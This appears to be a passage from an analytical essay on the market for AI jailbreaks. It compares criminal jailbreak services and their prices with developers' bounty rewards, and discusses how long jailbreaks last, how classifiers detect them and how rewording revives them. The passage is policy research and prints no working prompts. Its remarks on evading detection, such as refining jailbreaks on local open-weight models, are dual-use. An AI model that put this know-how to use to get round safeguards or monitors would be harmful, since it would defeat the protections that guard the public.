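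A few sellers charge more. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a chatbot that costs $300 a month, supposedly because it runs on the seller's own models and servers and keeps the customer's data private. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* mentions DarkestGPT, which starts at 0.0015 bitcoin a month, or $150 when a bitcoin is worth $100,000. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* reports that the many smaller services start at a few dozen dollars and that professional systems can cost thousands. Customers who pay thousands are paying for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits.

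| Date | Goods | Price | Asked or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Evil-GPT, bought outright | $10 | Asked; the researchers bought a copy | Lin and colleagues |
| 2023 | WolfGPT, bought outright | $150 | Asked; the researchers bought a copy | Lin and colleagues |
| 2023 | DarkGPT, 50 messages | $0.78 | Asked | Lin and colleagues |
| 2023 | BlackhatGPT, one month | $199 | Asked; the researchers paid and got nothing | Lin and colleagues |
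| July to September 2023 | WormGPT, all known takings | $28,325 | Paid, in 84 payments | Lin and colleagues |
| 2025 | Altered versions of Grok and Mixtral, one month | €60 | Asked | Red Hot Cyber |
| Undated | DarkestGPT, one month | From 0.0015 bitcoin | Asked | Cisco Talos |
| Undated | Xanthorox, one month | $300 | Asked | Trend Micro |
| March 2026 | Black-market key to Claude | $4 | Asked, according to Trim | Maor |
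| June 2026 | Claude jailbreaks on Telegram | None stated | Neither | ZeroFox |
| June 2026 | Trim's scanner, for the first 50 testers | Free | Neither | Maor |
| 2026 | Kriminal, one month | $12.99 to $99 | Asked | ThreatDown |
| August 2026 | Luciferus on the forum, one month | $35 to $75 | Asked | Markovic |
| August 2026 | Luciferus on its own website, one month | $22 to $47.14 | Asked | Markovic |

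These prices need more caution than the brokers' price lists do, because the same product can have several prices. Lin and colleagues found FraudGPT at €90 a month, while Rapid7 says it cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in the same year. Still, almost everything in the table costs less than $300, while the lowest advertised price for an iPhone chain is in the millions. The two prices are probably for different things, because the gap is too large for bargaining or exaggeration to plausibly explain.

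### Fraud and exaggeration

Many customers get less than the seller promised, or nothing. Cisco Talos reports that fraud is so common among sellers of criminal chatbots that many criminals prefer to misuse legitimate ones. Rapid7 refers to "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram. After WormGPT closed in August 2023, Kaspersky found many websites that still offered paid access to it. The sites promised a free trial and then demanded payment. WormGPT's developers had been warning customers about such copies before it closed.

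A seller can also deliver a working chatbot and lie about what it is. TrendAI's *Back to the hype* identifies BlackhatGPT as a ChatGPT jailbreak that its seller passed off as an original product. Any customers who received access were paying $199 a month for something they could have had from ChatGPT and a free prompt. Rapid7 found that recent products with the WormGPT name share no code with the original and often just pass questions on to Grok or Mixtral.

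Hughes and colleagues quote a 2024 forum post in which the apparent developers of a well-known criminal chatbot described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak, and they blamed journalists for making the product sound dangerous.

Nearly all the evidence on this trade since 2025 comes from companies that sell protection against it, among them Cato Networks, Cisco, Rapid7, ReliaQuest, Sophos, ThreatDown, Trend Micro and ZeroFox. ThreatDown ends its article on Kriminal by telling readers they have six months to prepare and inviting them to download a report. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Sellers in this trade also have an incentive to exaggerate, because a frightening reputation attracts customers.

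The companies' reports are still useful. A price on a website is easy to check, and a security company gains little by misquoting it. Talos and Rapid7 both say that much of the market is fraudulent or overpriced, which deserves particular weight because it goes against their interest. Claims about what a product can do or where the trade is heading deserve less weight. For example, Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* described the market at the end of 2025 as consolidating around durable jailbreak services, while Rapid7 called it volatile and full of short-lived brands six months later.

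Hughes and colleagues have no products to sell, but their method could miss criminals who make good money with a jailbreak and so have reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that forum members gain status by showing off methods that work, and that the forums do contain evidence of working methods for other uses of AI, such as flooding search engines with spam. That is a fair answer for ordinary forum members, but it is less convincing for organised criminal groups and governments, which the study leaves out. The data also end in December 2025, before the models that Trim and d4rm3an were writing about.

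### Selling a service instead of a secret

Arrow's paradox made it hard for Miller to sell his Linux exploit, because the agency couldn't test it without having it. A jailbreak service mostly avoids this problem, because the seller can provide the answers customers want while keeping the jailbreak on his own server. Customers can try the free version first, and they lose only a month's fee if the seller disappears. The seller can cut off anyone who stops paying. With these protections, the two sides don't need an escrow service, a lawyer or a mutual contact to arrange the sale.

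So Premise 3 holds for services, though there is a good deal of cheating. But a subscription price is poor evidence for or against Premise 2. Kriminal's customers pay for a working website, an account that is not in their own name, and the use of an expensive model. Very little of the $12.99 is for the jailbreak. ThreatDown asked the chatbot for its hidden instructions and received them in full, so any customer could have had the jailbreak for free. Lin and colleagues also examined free chatbots on public websites, and any visitor could read the jailbreak prompts behind 143 of them. Owners who thought their prompts were very valuable would presumably have hidden them.

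A government that buys an iPhone exploit chain wants to be the only one with it, but Kriminal's customers lose nothing directly if a thousand other people use the same jailbreak. Kriminal's owner wants as many customers as possible, so he has to advertise, and xAI can find his advertisements as easily as criminals can. All his customers' questions also pass through xAI's computers.

A low price can bring in a large income only if many people pay it. To match the $50,000 that Miller received for one exploit, Kriminal would have to sell about 500 months of its most expensive subscription, at $99 a month, and it would still have to pay for the models. To match the $5 million at the bottom of Crowdfense's range for an iPhone chain, it would need about 4,200 customers paying $99 a month for a year. That is nearly twice as many users as it claims to have, and its count may well include people who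 pay nothing. WormGPT has the best documented revenue so far, $28,325 in eight weeks, and it closed in August, before those eight weeks were over.

Judging by the visible market, someone who discovers a new jailbreak can either sell prompts on Telegram, for an unknown but probably small sum, or set up a business. The business takes skills that have little to do with finding flaws, because she has to find customers, take payment, and replace accounts that the AI developer closes. She could also offer her jailbreak to someone who already runs such a service. But the operator can get by with well-known jailbreaks, as the developers quoted by Hughes and colleagues did, or use an open-weight model that needs no jailbreak, like the one apparently behind Luciferus.

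None of the transactions described here is the sale of an exclusive jailbreak to one rich buyer, which would be the best support for the argument from the exploit market. The sellers are forum members, and their customers seem to be mostly small-time criminals and the curious. An exclusive sale could still have happened elsewhere. Researchers study Hack Forums and Telegram because they can get in, and an intelligence agency that wanted a universal jailbreak would have no reason to shop there. If a government has bought one through a broker, under the kind of non-disclosure agreement that Crowdfense uses for exploits, a study of forum posts would not detect it. Crowdfense's offers for iPhone chains also don't show what it or any other broker would pay for a jailbreak.

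## What developers pay for reports, and how large the gap is

Premise 2 requires an outsider who values a finding at more than the developer pays for a report. The jailbreak trade gives only a rough idea of what outsiders would pay. Developers' payments are easier to look up, and they vary widely with the kind of finding.

AI developers run two kinds of bounty programme. Security bounties reward reports of ordinary software flaws, such as one that lets an attacker into other people's ChatGPT accounts. Safety bounties reward people who get a model or an agent to do something harmful. The largest sums in the headlines are for software flaws, so someone with a jailbreak can't claim them.

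### Software flaws

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000. OpenAI said in an early version of its rules that it would not pay for jailbreaks, because model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People could still report jailbreaks on a separate form, but without pay. Someone who got ChatGPT to write malware would therefore earn nothing for reporting it, even if the malware worked.

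OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it kept that figure, raised the rewards below it and added bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's developer platform can now earn $30,000 before bonuses. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

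The $172,000 in the headline is an example OpenAI gave, and Clubic notes that OpenAI had not paid this sum to anyone. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI starts with $100,000 for an exceptional flaw, multiplies it by 1.30 if the affected feature is new and by 1.15 if the report is very good, and then applies a loyalty bonus for its most established participants. The result is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15.

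Another of OpenAI's examples is more relevant to most finders. OpenAI used to pay $6,500 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the same flaw could now earn $51,577, which is the new $30,000 maximum with all three bonuses. A newcomer who finds it in an old feature and reports it well would get at most $34,500, still more than five times the old reward.

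### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for some jailbreaks, through separate programmes with much narrower scopes. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That programme covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000, by invitation only, for jailbreaks that got past filters it had not yet released, and the scope no longer included cyberattacks.

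By March 2026 the maximum reward was $35,000 and the scope had narrowed to biology. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a finder applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement, and receives a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the model to attack. Anthropic scores the answers she gets from the model for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

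OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a full reward of $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions in a fresh chat without setting off its moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000, made the programme permanent and extended it to GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI can choose to pay smaller sums for partial successes.

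A developer's discretion over whether to pay lowers p, the chance of getting the bounty in our rule for reporting and selling. An iPhone researcher who captures one of Apple's Target Flags can prove how far her exploit went, but a jailbreak finder has to hope that her answers score well on a rubric she may never see and that nobody else reported the jailbreak first.

### Hijacked agents

Agent exploits fall somewhere between these two kinds of programme. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March, mainly for attacks that use planted text. The bounty also covers agents that take harmful actions on their own, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around account bans. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope.

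OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for a report and decides the amount itself, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the maximum, a finder has to describe a serious, consistently reproducible problem and give clear steps to fix it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it cannot reward requests for general product improvements. So a person who shows that an agent is too trusting, but doesn't know how to fix it, may well get nothing.

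To qualify for a reward, a hijacking attack also has to work at least half the time. This rule makes reviewing easier, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a criminal who sends planted text to 1,000 people and succeeds 5 per cent of the time still has 50 victims.

Google's programme, revised in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data through one of its main AI products, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, probably because it includes bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks are excluded because Google thinks a bounty is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes. Google wants people to report those through the product's feedback button, so that it can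 record the model and context.

| Programme | What it rewards | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Software flaws | $100,000, or $171,925 with every bonus | Anyone |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
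| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Attacks on users and systems through AI products | $20,000 before any bonus | Anyone |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Mostly agent exploits | $7,500 | Anyone |

Other developers offered less when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven of them in July 2025. Only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, and DeepSeek, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu had no jailbreak bounty at all. Kriminal and other criminal services have run on xAI's model Grok, so in mid-2025, at least, a person who knew how to jailbreak it could make a little money from criminals but had no bounty to claim from xAI. The comparison is more than a year old, and some of these companies may have changed their policies since, as OpenAI has.

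None of the programmes in the table lists a price for a dangerous-capability finding as such. In the biology bounties the company writes the questions, so a finder can show that the safeguards fail on a danger the company already had in mind. A tester who discovers that a model can do something harmful that nobody thought to ask about has no obvious place to claim payment. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes bounties for this kind of discovery, such as showing in a controlled setting that a model can copy itself and keep running without help. The paper calls the idea very underdeveloped.

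### What finders have received

The highest reward in a programme is a poor guide to what people earn from it. OpenAI's security bounty has the longest public record.

By mid-June 2023 OpenAI had accepted 50 reports and paid an average of about $786 for each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. About a year later, Techopedia found 112 rewards and an average of $503.76. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported 417 rewards in March 2026, with an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. Between the last two counts, OpenAI raised its maximum reward fivefold, and the average rose by $87. The changes of November 2026 should help the typical finder more, because they apply to medium and high-severity flaws as well as to rare, exceptional ones.

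Even a serious flaw can earn a small fraction of the maximum reward. Punto Informatico reports that Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. The same article gives access to users' messages as an example of a flaw that could earn $100,000. The two cases may have differed in how many users were exposed or how hard the attack was, but those differences would have to be large to explain a 20-fold gap.

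In another case from 2026, researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's account and from there into the company's internal code. OpenAI paid them $6,500, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that OpenAI said the reward covered only the flaws in its own systems. The attack had started in another company's forum software, which was out of scope. OpenAI's explanation follows the rules, but the access would have been just as useful to a spy agency that wanted its code.

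In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) recounts reporting that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like a stranger's medical records. Reviewers closed the report as not reproducible, but later reopened it, gave it the highest priority rating and awarded him $2,000. OpenAI fixed the underlying problem but did not confirm that the records were real.

The safety bounty for agents has paid even less. Quinn found two rewards in the first few days, averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six rewards in total and a recent average of $250, the lowest sum OpenAI pays. If the four later rewards were $250 each, all six total $2,000, while a single finder could in theory earn $7,500. The six rewards probably cover less than four months, because OpenAI announced the programme in March 2026 and the post was apparently written before the biology reward doubled that July. The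 post gives July 2025 as the start date, which would make the $2,000 look like a year's rewards.

We can't use these low figures to judge the biology bounties, whose results are private. We know what OpenAI would pay for a universal biology jailbreak, but not whether anyone has collected the bounty.

Google's record is a little better. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists over 140 reports in the first year, about one in six of which led to a fix. Rewards came to more than $50,000, or a little over $2,000 per fix. Payments grew quickly in the second year, and the total had passed $430,000 by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. All of the rewards were for findings other than jailbreaks.

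### Other lawful buyers

A finder whose discovery falls outside a developer's rules may be able to earn money from it elsewhere without hiding it. Mozilla's 0din programme, which began in 2024, buys jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models and informs the developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests with cash prizes for getting models to misbehave, and AI developers sponsor some of these contests. Both routes count as reporting here because someone who can fix the problem hears about it.

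The hacking contest Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025. It offers prizes for exploits against the software around models, such as the servers that run them and the databases they search, but not for jailbreaks.

These buyers change the comparison in Premise 2. B, the bounty in the rule, should be the best lawful offer a finder can get, which may be more than zero even for a jailbreak that OpenAI doesn't reward. However, a contest is open for a limited time, covers only the models and tasks the organisers choose, and splits its money among many entrants, so it may not suit someone who already has a finding and wants to be paid this week.

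### Against the price of an iPhone chain

The gap looks largest when the best jailbreak bounty is compared with the best price for an exploit. Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, which is 100 to 140 times OpenAI's $50,000 jailbreak bounty. If brokers actually pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised prices, the ratio falls to between 30 and 98.

These ratios compare prices for two different goods, so they are weaker support for Premise 2 than they appear. Crowdfense and Apple both offer money for the same iPhone exploit chain, so a researcher who has one can choose between them, but someone who finds a jailbreak has no known broker's offer to compare with the bounty.

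If an intelligence agency ever valued a jailbreak at even 2 per cent of the price of an iPhone exploit chain, it could outbid OpenAI.

### Against what sellers take in

A second measure is what criminals have paid. WormGPT's two known addresses received $28,325 in about eight weeks of 2023. At that rate, a full year would have brought in about $188,000, or 3.8 times OpenAI's biology bounty. So building a business on a jailbreak might look more lucrative than reporting it.

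But WormGPT operated for less than a year, and the whole service's known revenue, before the seller's costs, was only 57 per cent of the bounty. The market has also changed since then. The number of messages Kriminal claims, multiplied by its price per message, comes to less than 4 per cent of the bounty.

A more important mismatch is that WormGPT's customers wanted phishing e-mails and malware, while OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get answers to biological questions. A finder with a malware jailbreak can't choose between $188,000 from criminals and $50,000 from OpenAI, because OpenAI's biology programme would not pay her anything. For her, the gap is the full amount a criminal would pay. A finder with a biology jailbreak could get a substantial sum from the developer, but there is no sign of a criminal who would pay for it.

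The rule compares the value of reporting, pB + R − C, with the value of selling, qS − L − M. Suppose the finder with the biology jailbreak thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of getting the $50,000. She values the credit at $5,000 and puts the trouble of reporting at $3,000, so reporting is worth $22,000 to her. If she has a 50 per cent chance of completing a sale, and puts her legal risk and moral qualms at $20,000 in total, a buyer would have to offer more than $84,000. Without those concerns, she would still need an offer of more than $44,000. The advertised prices for jailbreak services and prompts are far below both figures.

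Suppose the credit is worth $1,000 to the finder with the malware jailbreak, and the trouble of reporting is the same. Reporting then leaves her $2,000 worse off. If she has no fears or scruples about selling, selling at any price is better than reporting. If legal risk and conscience cost her $20,000, she would need an offer above $36,000 for selling to beat reporting, and above $40,000 for it to beat doing nothing. She is unlikely to get such an offer, so she will probably neither sell nor report.

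The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy for jailbreaks that developers don't pay for, because a buyer has to offer very little. For the jailbreaks that worry developers most, it holds only if there is a rich buyer, and nobody has seen one yet.

### Against the harm

A third measure is what a report is worth to everyone who might otherwise get hurt. Suppose a universal biology jailbreak, over the whole time it works, adds one in a million to the chance of an attack that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million, or 20 times OpenAI's bounty. If the added chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $10,000 and OpenAI is overpaying. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 100, so this measure can support almost any view of the bounty.

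It also overstates the value of one report if other jailbreaks are available, because reporting one of three working methods doesn't stop an attacker who knows the other two.

Even a perfect estimate of the social cost would not show what a buyer would pay, because a terrorist who does $1 trillion of damage doesn't receive $1 trillion. The potential victims would gain from the report, but they number in the billions and can't make the finder a joint offer. The developer would bear only part of the damage, so it has reason to pay less for a report than the public would want. That may be a good argument for governments to add to the bounty, but it doesn't change the offers a finder has to choose between.

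### Whether higher rewards would help

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that developers should pay more for reports. Developers test their models before release, so the dangers that remain are the ones their tests missed, and outsiders may find them. The post proposes larger rewards for extreme cases, such as a model that can guide someone with no expertise through the whole process of making a weapon. It also argues for accepting attacks that work less than half the time, because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. Its other proposals are to pay for jailbreaks outside biology, let in more applicants, and publish examples of accepted and rejected reports.

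Rewards also pay for the search. Hacktron's wider project, which found flaws in several companies' products, took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI fees, according to NDTV Profit. If all three worked on it full time, at the $150,000 salary that Ablon and Bogart assumed, the labour cost $75,000. OpenAI's $6,500 paid for the AI and very little of the labour. (The part that concerned OpenAI took only a few hours of human time, and a security start-up probably valued the coverage in the Wall Street Journal at far more than the bounty.)

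The main objection is that money attracts bad reports. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. GitHub, which hosts other people's code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar surge (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's security bounty rules require a working demonstration and warn that the company may close theoretical reports written by AI.

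Checking reports takes time that staff could use to fix flaws. In Google's first year, about five in six AI reports led to no fix, similar to the rate for its other bounties. AI reports can be especially slow to check because text a model made up may look exactly like a real leak. Uzonyi argues that reviewers can tell the two apart only by searching the company's internal records, and his own report shows what may happen when they don't. A very high bounty could also tempt engineers to leave salaried jobs defending systems and look for flaws instead, though an average reward of $591 won't have persuaded many to do so.

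The objection about bad reports seems right, but it applies mostly to paying without a filter. When someone can produce a bogus report in a minute, a $500 reward will attract bogus reports almost as surely as a $50,000 one. OpenAI's November 2026 changes fit this view because they raise rewards and give more to people who write good reports and have a record with the programme.

Doubling the biology bounty to $100,000 would pay for more searching, but there is no known buyer to outbid. Paying a few thousand dollars for a universal jailbreak that produces malware might do more to keep findings off Telegram, because most sellers could probably get less there, but it could become expensive. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks in a year when OpenAI paid for none of them, and at $1,000 each they would have cost $1.4 million. People would presumably write many more if each one earned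 $1,000, so a developer would have to pay only for new methods that cover a whole class of requests.

Screening applicants also has a drawback, because it probably favours people who would report their findings anyway. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their affiliation and experience, and Anthropic also chooses whom to admit. A university researcher can easily meet these requirements, but someone like Trim, the crime-forum member, probably has no affiliation to list. He can still email a jailbreak to Anthropic, which asks for enough detail to reproduce it and doesn't promise to pay.

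## How AI flaws differ from software flaws as goods for sale

Premise 4 is that the secret lasts long enough to be worth buying. A good iPhone exploit can meet this condition because years may pass before somebody reports the flaw or Apple happens to rewrite the code. Jailbreaks seem to stop working much sooner, and they are also harder to keep exclusive and easier to replace.

### Fixes that reach everyone at once

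When Apple fixes a flaw, each owner still has to install the update, and attackers can keep using the flaw against owners who haven't. ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls and are used over the internet. The developer can change the model for everyone on the same day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a fix. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and to write code that exploited one of them. On June 12, 2026, the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time in Anthropic's own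 tests, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A quick fix can therefore annoy paying customers, so a developer may hesitate to make one for a minor jailbreak.

A classifier is useful here because retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's training may lag behind the latest jailbreaks by months, while its developer can update a separate classifier far more often. In their tests on jailbreaks and ordinary requests from February to December 2023, a classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. With weekly retraining, the miss rate over the whole period was about 0.3 per cent.

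Those numbers are discouraging for a seller. Even the nine-month-old classifier caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks, so most of the new ones must have closely resembled the old ones. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the classifier, and anyone charging a high price for a jailbreak would try to.

A fix may also block one wording of an attack without removing the underlying weakness. A software patch can remove the faulty line of code, but a model has no single line to remove. Shen and colleagues tried 55 well-known jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The prompts worked 69 per cent of the time on the March 2023 version, 67 per cent on the June version and only 10 per cent on the November version. But minor rewording raised the best prompt's success rate on the November version from 48 per cent to as much as 86 per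 cent. It usually took fewer than ten attempts to beat the original prompt's rate.

Buyers can reword a jailbreak that has stopped working to make it work again, which helps the seller. But if rewording an old prompt is that easy, they can start with a free one from Reddit instead of buying one.

Developers also don't always fix flaws quickly, even when they can. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) started with a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading models. They built a more general version and reported it to several companies. Some never answered, and others said that jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes. If developers don't act on reports of a flaw, it may last a long time even if it is public.

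### How long jailbreaks have lasted

There seems to be nothing like the RAND records for jailbreaks, and most of the available figures describe prompts that were already public.

Shen and colleagues sorted their prompts from 2023 into families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 largest circulated for an average of 208 days, and one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240. These figures count the days between the first and last sightings. They only roughly measure how long a prompt worked, because people may keep posting one that has stopped working or lose interest in one that still works. More recently, members of the crime forums that Hughes and his colleagues studied complained that a method usually lasted a week at most.

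The three versions of GPT-3.5 also show that jailbreaks may stop working in batches. The 55 prompts worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one, but most of them failed on the November version. A buyer with ten jailbreaks for one model could therefore lose nearly all of them in a single update. RAND's exploits stopped working one at a time, at a fairly steady rate, so a buyer with ten could expect most of them to still work a year later.

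Obscurity seems to have helped jailbreaks a little. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, which worked 16 per cent of the time on the November version, compared with 10 per cent for the famous ones. Three of the 129 still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. A jailbreak known to only one buyer might do better still, so figures for public prompts probably understate how long a secret one would last.

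Newer evidence on whether upgrades make models harder to jailbreak is mixed. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 known jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that they generally worked less well on newer models, most clearly within the same family. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Fable 5.1, the newest of its three models, was the easiest to jailbreak. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 8.19 per cent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.72 per cent against Fable 5.

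Success rates like these don't show whether the same attack survives an upgrade, which matters to the owner of a jailbreak. *JevBreak* (2026) reports this for attacks that add text to an input to make an AI system give a wrong answer. It compared two versions of a system called JEV on 981 test cases. The attack succeeded against the older version in 358 cases, and in 251 of these (70 per cent) it also succeeded against the newer one. In another 57 cases it succeeded only against the newer version. At least in this system, an upgrade that wasn't aimed at a particular flaw left it in place more often than not.

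### Using a jailbreak shows it to the developer

A spy agency uses an iPhone exploit on the target's phone, where Apple may never see it. But someone who uses a jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it to the developer's computers, along with their question. This is awkward for a criminal and worse for an intelligence agency, which would be sending its plans to a company, possibly a foreign one.

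Developers look at such records. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger set because it had enough detail about each to catalogue the techniques involved.

Piet and colleagues designed a system to detect new jailbreaks from such records. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the user's question from the text around it and tries the same text with ten other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. The system missed 4.1 per cent of effective jailbreaks, more than the retrained classifier did, but it caught techniques unlike any the classifier had been trained on. A jailbreak that works on more kinds of question is more valuable, but it is also easier for this system to detect.

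A careful finder can search for jailbreaks on her own computer without the developer learning anything. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading hosted ones. The customer still has to send the finished jailbreak to the hosted model, but someone has to notice it among millions of conversations. A person who uses it twice from a stolen account may well go undetected.

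### Copies and rivals

A jailbreak may be harder to keep exclusive than a software exploit. A dishonest customer can copy either one, but using an exploit usually takes some skill, and keeping it working takes more. A jailbreak may be a paragraph of English that anyone with an account can paste in. If one of the buyer's employees sends it to a friend, the buyer no longer has exclusive access. If it then stops working, the buyer may never find out why.

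Small groups can still sometimes keep a prompt to themselves. Shen and colleagues traced one family of jailbreaks that started on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing these prompts had explicitly asked one another not to post them in public, to avoid detection. This secrecy lasted for months without a contract, but a whole chat server knew the prompts, so they lacked the exclusivity that a broker demands.

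Attacks on the best-defended models may also be harder to copy than a paragraph of text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that jailbreaking these models for some kinds of request now takes longer and more sophisticated attacks, with a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes what is probably the same comparison as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. If an attack needs a skilled person to steer it throughout, the seller is selling her labour, which the buyer can't pass on to someone else.

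Searching for iPhone exploits takes rare skills, but anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and some people succeed by accident. *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes one such accident from August 2025. A researcher was producing artificial records of misbehaving AI agents to train a monitoring system and came across a universal jailbreak that worked on more than one model. The researcher reported it to the developers that had a way to receive such reports.

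AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. This lowers the price of a jailbreak in two ways. Someone else may find and report the same one, after which it stops working, or others may find different ones, which leaves the first working but gives buyers other options. The second effect is probably larger, because no seller can charge much when buyers have so many to choose from.

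Scarcity is much more plausible for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the other two. This is probably the research that AI Frontiers mentions, so the two sources shouldn't count as separate evidence.

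These figures are the cost of making a jailbreak instead of buying one. A sensible buyer won't pay thousands for a Grok jailbreak when a competent person can make one for $300. For Fable 5, we only know that the cost is above $14,000, possibly far above. AI Frontiers reports that somebody has since got a universal jailbreak to work on GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained help with cyberattacks, so the cost is finite for at least that model.

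### Free models as substitutes

Reading an iPhone's messages requires getting into that iPhone, but a buyer who wants a phishing e-mail can use any model that will write it. An open-weight model without safeguards is enough, such as the one apparently behind Luciferus. Open-weight models that do have safeguards are still about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones, according to Davies.

A jailbreak is therefore worth only the difference between what the jailbroken model can do and what the best freely available model can do. Anthropic made this comparison for the Amazon report and found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. On these results, a buyer should have paid nothing for the Amazon technique, even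 though export controls followed. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless, because it wanted its model back on sale.

A free open-weight model is a poor substitute for a jailbroken hosted model that is well ahead of it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested on five benchmarks whether jailbreaks make models less capable, as their strange wording might by distracting the model. On almost every jailbreak, more capable models lost no more ability than weaker ones. With several common techniques, the smallest of Anthropic's models became noticeably less capable, while the larger ones lost almost no ability. The buyer of a working jailbreak for a leading model therefore gets nearly all of that model's lead over the free ones, but only until an open-weight model catches up, which no contract with the seller can prevent.

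### What a month of secrecy is worth

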